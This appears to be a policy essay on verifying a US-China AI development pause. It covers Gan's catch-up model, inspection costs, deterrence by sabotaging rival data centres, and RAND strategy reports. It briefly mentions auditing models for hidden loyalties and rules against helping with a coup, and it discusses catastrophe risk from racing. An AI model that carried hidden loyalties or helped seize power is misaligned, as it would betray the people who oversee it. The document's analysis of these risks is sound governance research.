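Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want outsiders to audit models for hidden loyalties, developers to build in rules against helping with a coup, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems. Sharing access conflicts with keeping a lead over other countries, because every additional user is another possible source of leaks. A single national project would be easier to protect from China but harder for Americans to check.

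### How long a rival has to respond

Suppose that two countries agree to pause and one of them secretly resumes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the model of the takeoff period to work out how much time the other would have. The follower in this model makes progress through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the capability gap G each month:

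follower's speed = a + δG.

If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and so does the amount left to copy. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the follower needs

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months to catch up. Set the gap at 100 units, and suppose the follower gains 3.4 units a month from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. At that pace it would cover the gap in six months, which is what it means to be six months behind. But when it is halfway there, diffusion adds only 6.6 units a month, and near the end it adds almost nothing. Catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

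During a pause, both countries keep adding chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but a country that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with. After two years, the follower's catch-up time has fallen by more than half:

| Months into the pause | Time for a cheating follower to catch up | How fast inspectors must find a secret project, on average | Can the agreement hold? |
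|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

Inspectors can be this slow because they only have to make cheating no better, on average, than complying. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. A cheater that inspectors catch in time gets 1, because its rival goes back to racing. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, a cheater would still succeed about two times in three, but it would average only 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5 points, no more than if it complied.

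Inspections also cost something, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 points it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed price, that buys inspections that find a secret project after 18 months on average, with a 32% chance of finding it within 6.9 months. The agreement can hold as long as a cheater needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is true until month 18.9. Gan then changes the assumptions one at a time:

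| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

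Shared safety research makes complying with a pause safer, so each country has more to lose by cheating. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race, and a three-year pause that both observe lowers it to 2.3%. But the 2.3% figure assumes that the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other's AI. Without that protection, the chance is still 79% even with a two-year pause.

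### What equal compute would do to an agreement

A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, because it relies on its own research, which does not fade as the gap closes. Detecting it in time would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Cheaper inspections might save the agreement at first. If inspections cost half as much, a cheater's catch-up time would only have to exceed 3.45 months, but by Gan's formula the catch-up time would fall below that threshold after about five months.

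Supporters of export controls usually say that a wide compute gap lets the United States slow down alone, but the gap also gives it longer to catch China cheating on a mutual pause. Leaks matter even more in Gan's scenario, where halving the rate of diffusion would raise the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would raise it to only 13.5.

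But China would also need protection from American cheating, which Gan discusses much less. The main example assumes that China would have 12 months to respond to an American breakout, however long the pause had lasted. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement can fail after 12.4 months instead of 18.9. The United States could also hide far more chips than China could. That gap makes a pause safer for Washington but riskier for Beijing, which would have good reason to demand stricter inspections of the United States than of itself.

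The 12-month catch-up time is also an assumption. Gan takes it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then calculates that for both to be true, 81% of the follower's progress must come from diffusion, or learning from the leader. The simplified formula would give 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share directly.

The result also implies that the follower is very weak on its own, with independent research running at 13% of the leader's speed, equivalent to having 1.7% of the leader's compute. By Parrack's count, China has about a ninth of the leader's compute, which at Gan's exponent of 0.5 would give it a third of the leader's speed. When Gan tried followers with 27% and 42% of the leader's speed, their agreements lasted eight months and two and a half months respectively. On today's chip counts, the pause in the main example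 could therefore become unstable within its first year.

Gan and Sytsma make very different assumptions about how quickly followers learn. In Gan's model, diffusion alone would halve the capability gap in about six and a half months, while in Sytsma's, the fastest natural catch-up in technology would take more than two years to halve the gap. Gan and Sytsma measure technology differently, so the comparison is rough, but Sytsma's hundredfold gaps would probably be rarer if knowledge spread as fast as Gan assumes.

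The points that Gan awards for each outcome are also illustrative, and the agreement can fail if the assumed danger of a race changes. The main example sets the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both countries comply and 40% if both race. If the governments instead believe that racing from the start would bring an 80% chance of catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart is then not believable, so no amount of inspection deters cheating. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat believable, but the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If racing is much less dangerous, with a 28% chance of catastrophe, a pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

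Gan's results also depend on what a breakout would achieve. In the main scenario, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it while it lasts. A few months might be enough if hacking could disable the leader's data centres, but the follower would probably run out of time if it had to build new weapons first.

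The window shrinks because compute grows, so an agreement that also limited new chips would weaken quickly only if chips kept arriving in secret. Without that limit, inspectors would have to detect cheating faster every year. A promise to detect it within ten months would be good enough at the start of the pause, but a year later a cheater would need only 8.6 months to catch up, so the warning would arrive too late.

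### The same test for deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states disable a rival's project before it reaches superintelligence, so these states would also have limited time to act. A 1989 US government assessment of nuclear verification, which Gan cites, distinguishes between collecting information, judging whether cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. A state planning sabotage would need to do all three without inspectors on the ground.

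To respond in time, a state would have to discover that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, even though the rival's data centres might look unchanged from outside. It would then have to decide whether this was a bid for superintelligence or ordinary research. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 15 months to get halfway from automating engineering to surpassing every human expert, and three months to cover the other half. A state that waited until the acceleration was obvious might have only those three months to confirm it, make a decision and attack. If the state took 18 months on average to discover a secret project, as Gan's inspectors do when the two countries pay the most they are willing to for inspections, it would have a 15% chance of finding one within three months.

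Rivals who act early have worse evidence, but if they wait for the project to advance and the evidence to improve, the time left for milder methods runs out. Suppose spies examine 1,000 suspicious projects, 50 of which are real bids for superintelligence, and judge each project correctly 90% of the time. They would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A false alarm does little harm if the response is closer surveillance, but a missile strike on a nuclear power over a false alarm could start a war.

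Sabotage would also be easier against the country with fewer large data centres. China seems to have only a few very large sites, whereas American companies could move work among many. The threat of sabotage would therefore probably restrain China more than the United States, although the United States is most likely to have a lead that rivals would want to stop. Tampering with software might reduce this difference, since the same flaw could affect every site at once.

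RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw a different lesson from the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race. A country that could absorb an attack and still defend itself would have less reason to strike first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects threats of preventive war and favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. But data centres that can survive an attack are harder to stop if they are being used to build something dangerous. A government that makes its AI projects robust therefore weakens the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on.

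### Planning without knowing whether a lead is decisive

Governments may have to choose a policy before anyone knows whether a decisive lead is possible. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence through AGI. A leading country that kept its best AI from its allies, for example, might become more powerful but lose influence over them.

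Given this uncertainty, RAND proposes a "Freedom of Action" strategy, which keeps as many options open as possible. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarises it in the newsletter *Import AI 473*. RAND compares seven policies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a global moratorium, the destruction of foreign projects, and leaving safety to the market. The best choice depends on how close the danger is, whether people can coexist with advanced AI, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage, and whether one country can suppress another's AI programme.

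RAND recommends spending money now, before these questions are answered, on things that would be useful under several policies, such as AI safety, better information about who has how much compute, emergency plans, and technology for verifying agreements. Clark thinks the United States is instead spending everything on developing AI faster.

Verification technology shows why it makes sense to keep options open. It would be essential for a pause, and it would also help in spotting a secret project and judging whether a rival was racing at all. But Sytsma found that acting early often mattered more than acting forcefully, so a government that kept every option open until it was certain could find that the best ones no longer worked.

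### What inspectors can check, and what governments are discussing

Plan A depends on inspectors who count chips and audit data centres, which nobody has tried between rival powers. Gan treats whether such inspections would work technically as an open question, and Clark's summary of the RAND strategy lists verification technology among the things the United States still has to build.

Current counts of China's chips are much less precise than Plan A would require. Plan A would leave 1.5% of chips unaccounted for, which is about 42,000 H100-equivalents on ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips alone has a range about thirty times that size. Inspectors with access to sales records and buildings could count chips much more accurately than researchers working from satellite images and journalists' interviews. But China would still have to admit to the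 smuggled chips, and American officials would have to believe that it had declared them all.

Inspectors would also have to audit the chips' work. METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of the effort this takes, even at a cooperative company. It lasted eleven weeks, more than half of the 4.4 months that a follower with equal compute would need to catch up. Permanent monitoring would be quicker than a one-off study, but a cheating country would cooperate less than Anthropic did. Gan's price for monitoring also leaves out the harm from any secrets that inspectors learn.

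Some American and Chinese experts see a basis for talks. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, RAND's Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their future and the great powers stay reasonably stable. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a Chinese version. In an introduction to it, Yuan (2026) says the most striking idea is that the two countries share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". Chinese academics' interest in an American report is a hopeful sign, but it does not show what the Chinese government would accept.

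The American and Chinese governments have had more immediate matters to settle. In early September, ahead of a visit by Xi Jinping to Washington, CNAS (2026) listed the big decisions as whether and how to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking technology, and how the United States should regulate capable Chinese open models. Both concern managing the competition. The hotline that the American government plans could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. This would help most in the last few months before superintelligence, when each side would have little time to interpret the other's actions. But neither government could use the hotline to find out whether the other had secretly resumed development.
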